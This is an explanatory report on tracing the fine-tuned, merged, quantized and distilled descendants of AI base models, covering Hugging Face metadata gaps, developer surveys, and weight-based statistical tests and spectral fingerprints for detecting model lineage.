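# Tracing the fine-tuned and distilled descendants of an AI base model

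## What counts as a descendant of a base model, and why would anyone trace one?

A base model is an AI model that a developer trains from random starting numbers and that other people reuse to make new models. Its descendants are all the models made from its weights or trained on its outputs, directly or through intermediate models. A popular base model can have tens of thousands of descendants. Hugging Face, the main public site (or hub) for storing and downloading models, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on comparing models through their weights. Many of these models' makers give no reliable account of what they started from.

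A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The trained weights are stored in a file, which is about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights at two bytes each. Anyone who has the file can run, copy or change the model.

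### Five ways to make one model from another

Full fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new data. The child starts with all the parent's weights and ends with the same number of weights, most of them slightly different. If the parent's weights are W, the child's are W + ΔW, where ΔW is usually small compared with W. The test set in *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on recognising related models, includes fully fine-tuned children of Meta's Llama-2-7B for finance, mathematics, Chinese and computer code.

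An adapter is the ΔW on its own. Its maker freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of added ones, most often by writing the change to each table as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent as many. An adapter works only with its base. The user can load the two side by side or merge them permanently. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) gives the merged weights as the base weights plus ΔW. The merged model is a single file, like any full fine-tune.

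A quantized copy contains all of the parent's weights, rounded to fewer possible values so that each takes up four or eight bits instead of sixteen. This shrinks a 14-gigabyte model to roughly four or seven gigabytes. The copy has no new purpose, and making it often requires no further training. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the rounding changes the numbers but preserves what the model does. Very coarse rounding, however, reduces quality somewhat.

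Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models. In the simplest version, the child's weights are a weighted average of two parents' weights, αA + (1 − α)B, with no training. The parents' weight tables must be the same size. In practice, the parents nearly always need a common ancestor too, because networks trained separately from random starting weights store similar abilities in different places, and averaging them usually produces a useless model.

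Distillation differs from other kinds of descent because no weights pass from one model to the other. A developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The student may match the teacher's answers closely, but *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) still describes it as a "separate model with its own checkpoint", or saved set of weights. The student usually starts as a copy of some other base model, so its weights have a separate history.

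Many changes to an AI product don't create a descendant of its base model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques for adapting a trained model. Several of them, such as writing standing instructions or letting the model look things up in a company's documents, change what the model reads but not its weights. The survey also criticizes the use of "fine-tuning" for full updates, partial updates and adapters alike, since the word in a model's description doesn't show which of these was done.

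Researchers also disagree about distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights. Copying the architecture or code is not enough, and neither is learning from a teacher whose weights the student doesn't share. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation has labels for fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges, but not for distilled models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes Hugging Face's fine-tune label to include them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses a broader definition that counts every model that affected the training, including one that only filtered the data. Under that definition, it found 1,060 dependencies behind four model releases, in chains of up to eight steps.

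A sensible middle rule counts a model as a descendant if it was built from the base model's weights or trained on its outputs. A weights-only rule would miss a company that copies a rival's model by training on its answers, which is one of the main things people want to catch. A rule that also included models used to filter training data would count tools as ancestors. Under the middle rule, outputs should count only if a developer gathered them in order to train on them. Text from ChatGPT is all over the web, so if stray outputs counted, almost every recent model would descend from it.

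### The family graph

A model family can be drawn as a graph in which each model is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to its child. The base model is the root, a model's generation is its number of steps from the root, and its lineage is the chain of arrows from the root to it. For example, the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are grandchildren of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with the instruction-following version as their parent. With fine-tuning alone, the graph is a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this tree as having one root, exactly one parent for every other model, and no missing models in between.

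A merged model has two or more parents, so a lineage that includes one is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Each link in the graph has a direction, and the links can't form a loop because a parent has to exist before its child. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) uses this kind of graph for the whole hub. A merged model can belong to more than one generation. If somebody merges a child of the root with a great-grandchild, the result is two steps from the root by one path and four by the other. The number of lines of descent can also double with each round of merging, so a model may have 32 lines to trace after five rounds. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that methods for inferring descent have mostly assumed a single parent.

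A distilled model descends from its teacher as well as from the model that supplied its starting weights. One model on the hub is named mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b. If the name is accurate, the model started with the weights of Mistral 7B and learned from the outputs of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which had itself learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Its ancestry would then include base models from three companies.

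### What a tester can see

When no reliable record exists, a tester has to compare the suspect model with a possible ancestor, and the choice of test depends on how much of each model the tester can inspect.

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads a model from the hub. With grey-box access, the tester can't see the weights but can submit text and see the probabilities the model assigns to it. Some companies sell this kind of access to their models. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs, as in an ordinary chat window. A tester who has the weights can run the model, and so can also use every grey-box and black-box test.

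To compare weights, a tester needs those of both the suspected descendant and its ancestor. The teachers that people most often suspect are closed commercial models, so a weight comparison may be impossible even when anyone can download the student's weights.

In March 2026, for example, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Outsiders had only black-box access. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer identified the base within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic, which contained the model name Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer had found a leaked label, not tested the model's descent, so the method would have failed if Cursor had renamed the model internally.

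### Four hard cases

Take a merge in which one parent has a share of 5%. Suppose both parents, A and B, are fine-tunes of the same root R, so that their weights are R + ΔA and R + ΔB. A plain average in shares of 95 and 5 gives

R + 0.95 ΔA + 0.05 ΔB.

The merge keeps the root's full contribution because the shares add up to one, but the change that B's maker introduced shrinks to a twentieth. The merge is therefore certainly a descendant of R, and it is a child of B by definition, though perhaps nobody would notice B's influence. A useful record would label the arrow from B to the merge with B's share. Finding the root is also a separate task from finding the parents. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that its method nearly always placed 50/50 and 25/75 merges under the correct root, but did not identify which models had been merged. *modelDNA* (2026) tries to estimate the shares by searching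 for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces a sample of the merge's weights.

A student may also start from the same base model as its teacher. Suppose a developer fine-tunes R into a teacher, then trains a fresh copy of R on the teacher's answers. R is then the student's parent by weights and its grandparent through the teacher. The definition easily covers this case, but testing for distillation is harder because any two children of R resemble each other even without it. A tester has to show that the student and teacher are more alike than ordinary siblings. In the extreme case, the teacher and student are the same model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a step in which the model receives a short hint about a mistake, and the developers then train the same model, without the hint, towards the probabilities it gave with the hint. This step is another round of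 fine-tuning and adds no ancestor.

Some models reuse only part of another model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, takes its image encoder (the part that converts a picture into numbers) from OpenAI's CLIP and its language part from Vicuna-1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2. LLaVA reuses weights from CLIP and then undergoes further training, so it counts as a descendant of CLIP even under the strict rule of *Economies of Open Intelligence*. But it descends only from CLIP's image encoder. It doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it can't inherit a flaw from it. The arrow from CLIP to LLaVA should therefore name the image encoder. A tester who compared only the language layers would find the link to Llama 2 but miss the one to CLIP.

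The last case is a model whose later training used more computing power than its base's training did, such as Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that a Cursor vice-president put the base's share of the total at about a quarter. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rest as continued training on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful work) that updated all the weights. One could argue that such a model is Cursor's own in every way that matters. This argument will come up more often, since improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*.

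But a model's descent depends on its history, not on how much computing power went into later training. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, and no amount of later training changes that. Computing power is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that some edits transform a model's behaviour with almost no computation. Heavy training can, however, weaken the evidence of descent. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, two measures of similarity between weights dropped clearly for some extensively fine-tuned models, so a test that finds no trace of an ancestor doesn't show that there was none.

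### What tracing is for

Casper and colleagues reduce the task to two questions: what model is this, and what has happened to it since its release? How completely someone needs to answer them depends on what they will use the answers for.

- To warn users of an inherited flaw, one needs the whole chain. A hidden fault can enter at any step, and long supply chains give a single bad actor more places to put one. Whoever discovers it has to find everything downstream, so the costly error is a missed descendant. (Whether a given flaw survives each step is a separate question.)

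- To enforce a licence, the owner must show that one particular model lies somewhere in the suspect's ancestry, possibly several steps up. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced a dataset behind the model SmolLM3 to a filter trained with the help of a Llama-licensed model, a link that few users of SmolLM3 would guess at. Here the costly error runs the other way. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst thing a lineage tool can produce, and *AttnDiff* warns of unfounded legal claims against honest developers.

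- To assign legal duties, a regulator needs the direct parent, the identity of whoever made the latest change, and some idea of how large the change was. The distant root matters less.

- To screen purchases by origin, a buyer needs the root, or all the roots, and the teachers as well if the rule extends to distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes the difficulty: people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from. A letter from Senator Cotton's office objects that American defence contractors write software with Cursor's Kimi-based tools. The law in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* orders the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, and has no clause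 on models that others fine-tune from DeepSeek's weights.

- To study how models spread, researchers need the direct parents of as many models as possible. They can live with mistakes about individual models if the errors do not all lean the same way, but the method has to be cheap enough to run on millions of files. For harmful models in circulation the demand is sharper, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list tools for tracing their origin among the research priorities of the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety.

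## What do model cards and hub metadata record, and how complete are they?

The easiest way to find a model's parent is to read its maker's description of it. On Hugging Face, this is the model card, a text file that the hub displays as the model's page. The body of the card explains what the model is for, how its maker trained it and where it fails. Above the body is a short header of labelled fields, the metadata, which the hub's software uses to sort and link models. Most of what researchers know about the size and structure of model families comes from one of those fields.

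### How the hub builds a family tree

The field is base_model, and it holds the hub name of the model that the maker started from. The header for a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might look like this (the lab and the dataset are invented):

```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
datasets:
- example-lab/contract-questions
base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

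The name of the `base_model` field is a little misleading, because the model listed there need not be the root of the family. The header of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists Qwen2.5-7B as its parent. The hub turns each header into tags. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists the tags of a smaller instruction-following model in the same series, including `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B`. Each header therefore records one link in the family graph, between a model and its parent. The hub assembles the rest of the graph by collecting all the headers that list the same parent, and visitors can filter for that parent's fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges.

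The base_model_relation field records the kind of link between a model and its parent. Makers can skip it because, according to Hugging Face, the hub will then infer it. The hub doesn't infer the parent, however, so if a maker leaves base_model blank, the model looks as if it had no ancestors.

For a merge, the maker lists several parents:

```yaml
base_model:
- example-lab/storyteller-7B
- example-lab/translator-7B
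base_model_relation: merge
```

The header's list of parent models doesn't record each parent's share, so a merge in which one parent contributed 5% looks the same as an even mixture. The header is even less suited to recording distillation, for which the hub has no label. Listing only the model that supplied the student's starting weights leaves out the teacher, while listing both makes the student look like a merge.

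Only the maker of the child model has to act to link it to its parent. Some makers type the parent's name themselves, and many training libraries write the metadata automatically when someone uploads a model. The documentation doesn't describe the hub comparing the two models or asking the parent's developer to confirm the link.

### How many descendants there are

Qwen has the most recorded descendants of any model family. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, gives totals of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen descendants a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, the total would reach about 175,000 by early December.

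Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high, at more than 300,000, according to an emailed company statement reported by Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had published two totals that count different things.

| Qwen descendants | Date | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 113,000 | March 2026 | models in the Qwen family on the hub | Hugging Face |
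| over 200,000 | March 2026 | every model on the hub with a Qwen tag | Hugging Face |
| 151,448 | August 2026 | Qwen-based models on the hub | Constellation Research |
| over 300,000 | August 2026 | Alibaba's total, with no published definition | Rai |

The two March figures come from the same site at the same time, so changing the definition alone can nearly double the figure. A tag is looser evidence than a base_model entry. A maker might add a Qwen tag because the model shares Qwen's architecture, or because it learned from Qwen's outputs.

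Some of the extra descendants Alibaba counts are probably on other sites. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) notes that the hub's download figures leave out platforms such as ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. Counts of descendants on the hub leave them out too, along with models that companies keep to themselves, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Without a definition from Alibaba, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from other platforms and how much from looser counting.

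Quantized copies also inflate the totals, since one popular model may have dozens of them, and they can shift credit from one family to another. The third-largest source of descendants in the August report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models. When somebody fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and lists that copy as the parent, the new model is credited to Unsloth if only direct children are counted. Counting the whole tree credits it to Qwen, provided that Unsloth listed the Qwen model as the parent in its own copy's header.

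Each repository, meaning one model page with its files, is counted separately, and a single project can have several. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), one model maker says that separate repositories for each checkpoint or version are standard practice. The count can also include a developer's own releases, such as Alibaba's instruction-following versions of its base models. The name "Qwen" covers more than 460 models released by Alibaba, according to Rai, so the August total averages about 330 descendants per release, though the real distribution is surely very uneven.

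*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a much narrower selection, measuring adoption from about 1,500 mainline open models from the leading developers. This suits its purpose of comparing those developers' influence, but tracing an inherited flaw requires the widest count, including duplicates.

Most models on the hub are rarely downloaded. According to Hugging Face, about half have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives similar figures from the August report, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of downloads. On a hub of about three million models, that is some 45,000 repositories, a far more manageable number to check.

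Popularity is a poor guide to a model's place in a lineage. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, began with the 148,729 models that at least one user had "liked" and followed their base_model fields upwards. This added 3,517 ancestors that nobody had liked, which an investigator who checked only well-known models would have missed.

### The shape of recorded families

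In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and mapped the model families recorded in the model card headers. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18 children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

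The other 128 descendants therefore all come through those two models, one of which has far more descendants than the other. If that model's maker had left base_model blank, a large part of the family would have been missing from IBM's tree. Because the record is made of single links, one missing entry near the top hides everything below it, even if all the later makers filled in their headers correctly.

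Most model families have many siblings but few generations. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent–child pairs connected by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. About one fine-tune in five therefore has a recorded grandparent, and about one in 17 has a recorded great-grandparent. The same data contain almost 120 million pairs of siblings, or an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model. The average is this high because a few models have enormous numbers of children. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most.

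Some families are exceptionally deep, reaching nearly 40 generations. Merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent, but each one can join two separate families. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the hub might end up in one connected graph. Many models would then no longer belong to a single identifiable family.

Laufer and colleagues count only the links that makers logged, so the real families are probably deeper than the recorded ones. A missing link splits a long chain into two shorter ones. If a maker enters the famous root instead of the little-known model they actually started from, a great-grandchild is recorded as a child. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of a model, such as the 0.5 and 1.8 billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5, as separate roots, since developers usually release each size as a separate base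 model.

### How many links are missing

On 8 August 2025, Jewitt and colleagues queried the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the hub. They found that 568,496 (29.6%) had a base_model entry and only 136,890 (7.1%) listed a training dataset.

Many of the 70% of models that list no parent never had a parent to list. Some are base models, and others are small networks trained from scratch for a single task, such as a student's exercise in teaching a program to play a simple game. A blank field is correct for all of them, but the hub doesn't distinguish "none" from "not given".

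The miss rate depends on the share of models that really have a parent. If that share is p, and if every recorded link is right, then the proportion of missing links is

1 − 0.296 / p.

If half of all models have a parent, 41% of the links are missing; if 80% do, 63% are missing; and if only 30% do, the record is almost complete. To find the actual share, somebody would have to draw a random sample of the models with blank fields and establish by other means where each came from. Until then, the audit supports only the weaker conclusion that a blank field is no evidence that a model has no parent.

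A recorded link may also be wrong, and Jewitt and colleagues didn't check whether the base_model entries were accurate. The datasets field gives some idea of how careless entries can be. The models in their filtered set referred to 12,514 distinct datasets, and the researchers could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. Names often lacked the part that identifies the owner.

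The 7.1% figure is easier to interpret, because every trained model has training data. Even so, some makers trained on data that isn't on the hub, and others describe their data only in the prose of the card. A quantized copy often has no training data of its own and could inherit its parent's entry. Jewitt and colleagues credited models with their ancestors' datasets and could then link 39,942 of 152,246 models (26%) to at least one dataset. These were models that someone had liked, plus their ancestors, so they were probably better documented than average. Still, inheritance can fill some of the gaps, but only where links to the parents exist.

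### Cards get thinner down the generations

A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no card. The median card was 2,073 characters long, or about 240 words. Models in families nearly always had a card, but this is almost true by definition, because the link to the parent model is in the card's header.

A child model's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, and many have a different licence. More of the text is also generated automatically. About 30% of descendants' cards contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, but not in those of merges or quantized copies, and Laufer and colleagues attribute them to fine-tuning libraries.

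Automatically generated cards are a poor source on how a model fails, but they may be better than handwritten ones for tracing. The training software has just loaded the parent's weights, so it can copy the parent's exact name into the card's header, which a hurried person may forget to do. The software will still record the wrong lineage in some cases, such as when someone downloads a model, renames the folder and trains from the local copy.

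*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hub as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 85% gave an explicit licence. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information cards contained about safety and governance. The developer's identity mattered far more. For example, cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related terms, while cards for Qwen models contained few.

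Chae and colleagues measured this by searching for keywords, which shows whether a card mentions a subject but not how well it covers it. From reading the cards, they also found that makers rarely disclose in any standard way when another model influenced theirs through synthetic training data, distillation or AI feedback (training in which one model grades another's answers). They call this "hidden heritage" and don't put a number on it. A leading model can therefore have a full card, a licence and a correct base_model entry while the models it learned from remain unknown.

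### Recovering a parent from the text

When the header is blank, the parent's name may still appear in the card's prose. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested this with HuggingBench, a benchmark that other researchers had built from a December 2024 copy of the hub. One task was to find the parent of each of 2,055 models, 94% of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's creators had removed the headers from the cards. Podstawski's program listed every hub model name in the remaining text, in order of appearance.

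The right parent was among the names in 54.3% of cases, and it was nearly always the first name. A more elaborate method, which predicts missing links from the other links in the hub's graph, put the right parent first in 44.2% of cases. Podstawski also scored both methods by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one point for a right answer in first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The program that read the cards scored 0.542 and the graph method 0.549. Listing the card's names first and the graph method's guesses after them raised the score to 0.831, so the two methods must often succeed on different models.

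These results probably overstate how well the method works. The test included only models whose parent somebody had recorded, and makers who fill in the header are more likely to mention the parent in the text as well. The success rate may be much lower among models with blank headers. But the program searched only for hub names, and a current language model reading the whole card would also recognize a description such as "we started from the small Llama 3".

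Similar metadata are a less reliable clue to a model's parent. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of models connected by fine-tuning and found that siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Fine-tuning tends to change the metadata in the same direction each time, for example from many languages to English only. An investigator who searches for the closest metadata match to a model with no recorded parent will therefore tend to find a sibling, which may be enough to identify the family but not the parent.

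### Why the gaps persist

In April and May 2026, Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 producers, who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 users, who had built such models into software on GitHub. The survey's percentages are rough because only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited users replied, and the researchers deliberately invited many recently active people.

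Just 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Their main obstacles were much the same:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across the hub, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
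| No clear link from a model to its parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Only 22% of the producers surveyed said they completely document more than four-fifths of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure always or often got in the way, almost 40% said the technical difficulty of capturing every detail did, and only about one in ten said the need to keep the base model confidential did. If these answers are honest, most gaps come from haste, and better software could close many of them. But people who conceal a model's origin are unlikely to answer a survey about documentation, so the results can't show how common concealment is.

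Producers and users also gave significantly different answers about where to record 16 of 20 kinds of information. For instance, two-thirds of producers put the training settings in the README file, while users most often look for them in a separate configuration file. An automated audit that checks only one field will count such information as missing when it is elsewhere in the same repository.

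To verify a base model, 60% of producers rely on the hub's tags and cards, 56% on academic papers and 48% on the reputation of the organisation behind it. Only 24% of producers and 15% of users inspect the model itself. When they learn of a flaw in a parent model, both groups mostly test their own model's behaviour instead of tracing its ancestry. This is sensible for someone with one model to protect, but it doesn't help anyone find the thousands of other descendants that may have the same flaw.

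### What a hub could change

The simplest reform would be to require an answer in the base_model field, with "trained from scratch" and "unknown" among the choices. An audit like that of Jewitt and colleagues could then measure how many models lack parent information without counting those trained from scratch. Users in the survey favoured making both a card template and the disclosure of parent models compulsory. One pointed out that Hugging Face already has the format and would only need to enforce it.

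Such a rule would soon cover a large share of models, even if nobody corrected old entries, because the hub is growing quickly. It had 1.92 million models in August 2025 and 3.27 million in November 2026. If Hugging Face had introduced the requirement in August 2025, it would already cover about 40% of the models there.

Producers are short of time, however, and are likely to fill in a compulsory form carelessly. 60% of them expected resistance to a mandatory industry standard for listing a model's components. It would be better to have software fill in the form. Training libraries could always write the parent's exact name and version into the header, and the hub could then copy the parent's own ancestry, datasets and known faults to the child's page. Chae and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which the hub passes on this information through each round of fine-tuning and redistribution,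 and add that developers could sign their cards cryptographically. The drawback is that if somebody enters the wrong parent near the top of a tree, every page below it will show the same mistake until someone corrects the source.

Warnings would catch some of these mistakes. When a card's text names a model that isn't in the header, the hub could prompt the uploader to confirm whether it is the parent. Podstawski's results suggest that the first model named in the text would be a good guess. Some warnings would be false alarms, because makers also mention other models for comparison, but the uploader could dismiss these with a click. The hub could also alert makers when a model's declared parent has disappeared, or when a quantized copy has a different number of layers from the model it supposedly copies.

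These records depend on makers who know a model's origins and are willing to disclose them. Some don't know, because the previous maker kept no record. Others have a motive to mislead. A company that has built on a rival's model in breach of its licence won't declare it, and a hobbyist may claim a famous parent to attract downloads. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to present their models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platform. To check descent, the hub would have to examine the model's weights, because someone who renames a copied model can enter a false name in a compulsory field.

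## Can descent be read from the weights?

When one model started from another's weights, a tester who has the weights of both can nearly always show statistically that the two are related, whatever the maker entered in the metadata. It is harder to tell which came first, and harder still to place a model correctly in a large family. A high similarity score means little until someone has checked how high unrelated models score. In 2025 and 2026, public accusations against two companies relied on scores that unrelated models can also reach.

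### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its own row of weights and passes on the result. These weights are random before training, so no unit has a particular function. Small differences between the starting weights then help determine which unit comes to respond to French text, say, and which to closing brackets.

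The order of the units makes no difference to the model. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, leaves the outputs the same. Two developers who train the same architecture on the same text may therefore end up with equally good models whose units have similar functions but different positions. Comparing unit 5 in one model with unit 5 in the other is then like comparing two random lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. For random lists of 4,096 numbers, the length of a row in Llama-2-7B, it typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

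Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly and doesn't reorder its units, so unit 5 in the child still resembles unit 5 in the parent and in the parent's other children.

### A test with a known rate of false alarms

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this difference into a statistical test. The test looks for evidence against the null hypothesis that the two models started from separately drawn random weights. Models that started separately count as independent even if they were trained on the same data. A distilled student that started from its own random weights also counts as independent of its teacher, so the test can't detect distillation.

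The basic version has four steps:

1. Compute a similarity score between model A and model B, for instance from the distance between their weights.
2. Make 99 copies of A and shuffle the hidden units of each copy at random. Every copy behaves exactly like A.
3. Compute the same score between each shuffled copy and B.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as A itself, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (1 + total number of copies).

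The shuffled copies are a fair comparison because random starting weights are equally likely to occur in any order and ordinary training treats all units alike. Shuffling A's units before training would have produced the same model with its units shuffled, so training could just as easily have produced any of the copies. If B has a separate origin, A's own ordering is no more likely to fit B best than any shuffled one, and A has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest of the 100. This false-alarm rate is exact, whichever similarity score the tester picks and whatever data the developers used.

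With 99 copies, however, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, which is too weak for anyone who checks thousands of models. Zhu and colleagues' faster version needs no copies. It pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, using every unit once and making the total similarity as high as possible. It then measures how well the pairing follows the original numbering:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

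where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the gap between unit i's number and its partner's. If every unit pairs with the unit of the same number, r is 1. If the pairing is random, r is close to 0, and with 11,008 units chance will rarely move it by more than 0.03. The tester converts r into a p-value for each layer and combines the layers into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. For the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B that they list, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Unrelated models gave unremarkable values, such as 0.60 for the original LLaMA and 0.36 for Amber. The test clearly identified the mathematics model Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2, even though its lineage includes 750 billion tokens of further training,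 more than a third as much as Llama 2's own training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama-2-70B.

A comparison of the models' predictions would have misled the tester. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, differed more from its parent in the probabilities it gave to the next token than two unrelated models did. (Later methods that see only outputs or probabilities have to work around this problem.)

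The guarantee against false alarms depends only on how A's developer trained A, so a company can test its own model against a suspect without trusting the suspect's maker. But the chance of detecting a real descendant also depends on the suspect. If someone copies a model and shuffles its hidden units, the copy will behave the same, but the test will probably no longer show a relationship.

### What changes when the suspect has been altered

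Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which they call robust, for suspects with shuffled units or a different architecture. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two rows of weights, a "gate" row and an "up" row, whose results the model multiplies together. Anyone who shuffles the gate rows has to shuffle the up rows in the same way, or the model stops working. The tester runs text through both models, pairs their units once by gate results and once by up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

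This test lacks the mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that nobody can separate the gate from the up rows without damaging the model, so the result isn't an exact p-value. It behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs, with values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. All the related pairs had values at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

They also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, which makes the models about as similar as two independent models can be. At four points during training, the robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. The last would be a false alarm at the common 5% threshold, though one low result among four isn't surprising. An accuser should demand a far smaller p-value anyway, since real descendants produce far smaller ones.

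Evading the robust test seems difficult. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, replaced its feed-forward layers (which contain the hidden units) one at a time with new random ones, and trained each replacement to imitate the original. The test still identified every retrained layer. They call this a "somewhat strong" adversary, and someone with more computing power might be better able to evade it.

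The robust test also works on individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it and training what was left. The test showed which layers of the larger model the smaller one had kept. In the first kept layer, the 8,192 remaining units were spread across the original 14,336. A similar comparison of individual weight tables showed that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares its embedding layer and some attention tables with Mistral-7B, even though their architectures differ. Investigators need this detail when a model reuses only part of another, as LLaVA does with CLIP's image encoder.

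Neither test can show how two models are related. A parent and child, two siblings, and a model and its great-grandparent all produce the same result, because the models in each pair share a random initialization.

### Spectral fingerprints

Pairing thousands of units in every layer is slow on a hub of three million models. A spectral fingerprint reduces each model to a few numbers that are easy to store and compare. It uses singular values, which measure how strongly a weight table stretches its input in different directions. Shuffling a table's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so the method needs no pairing step.

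He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compute one number for the gate table in each layer. They keep the largest singular values, usually 64 or 128 of them, and divide each by their total to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on. The layer's number is

f = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ),

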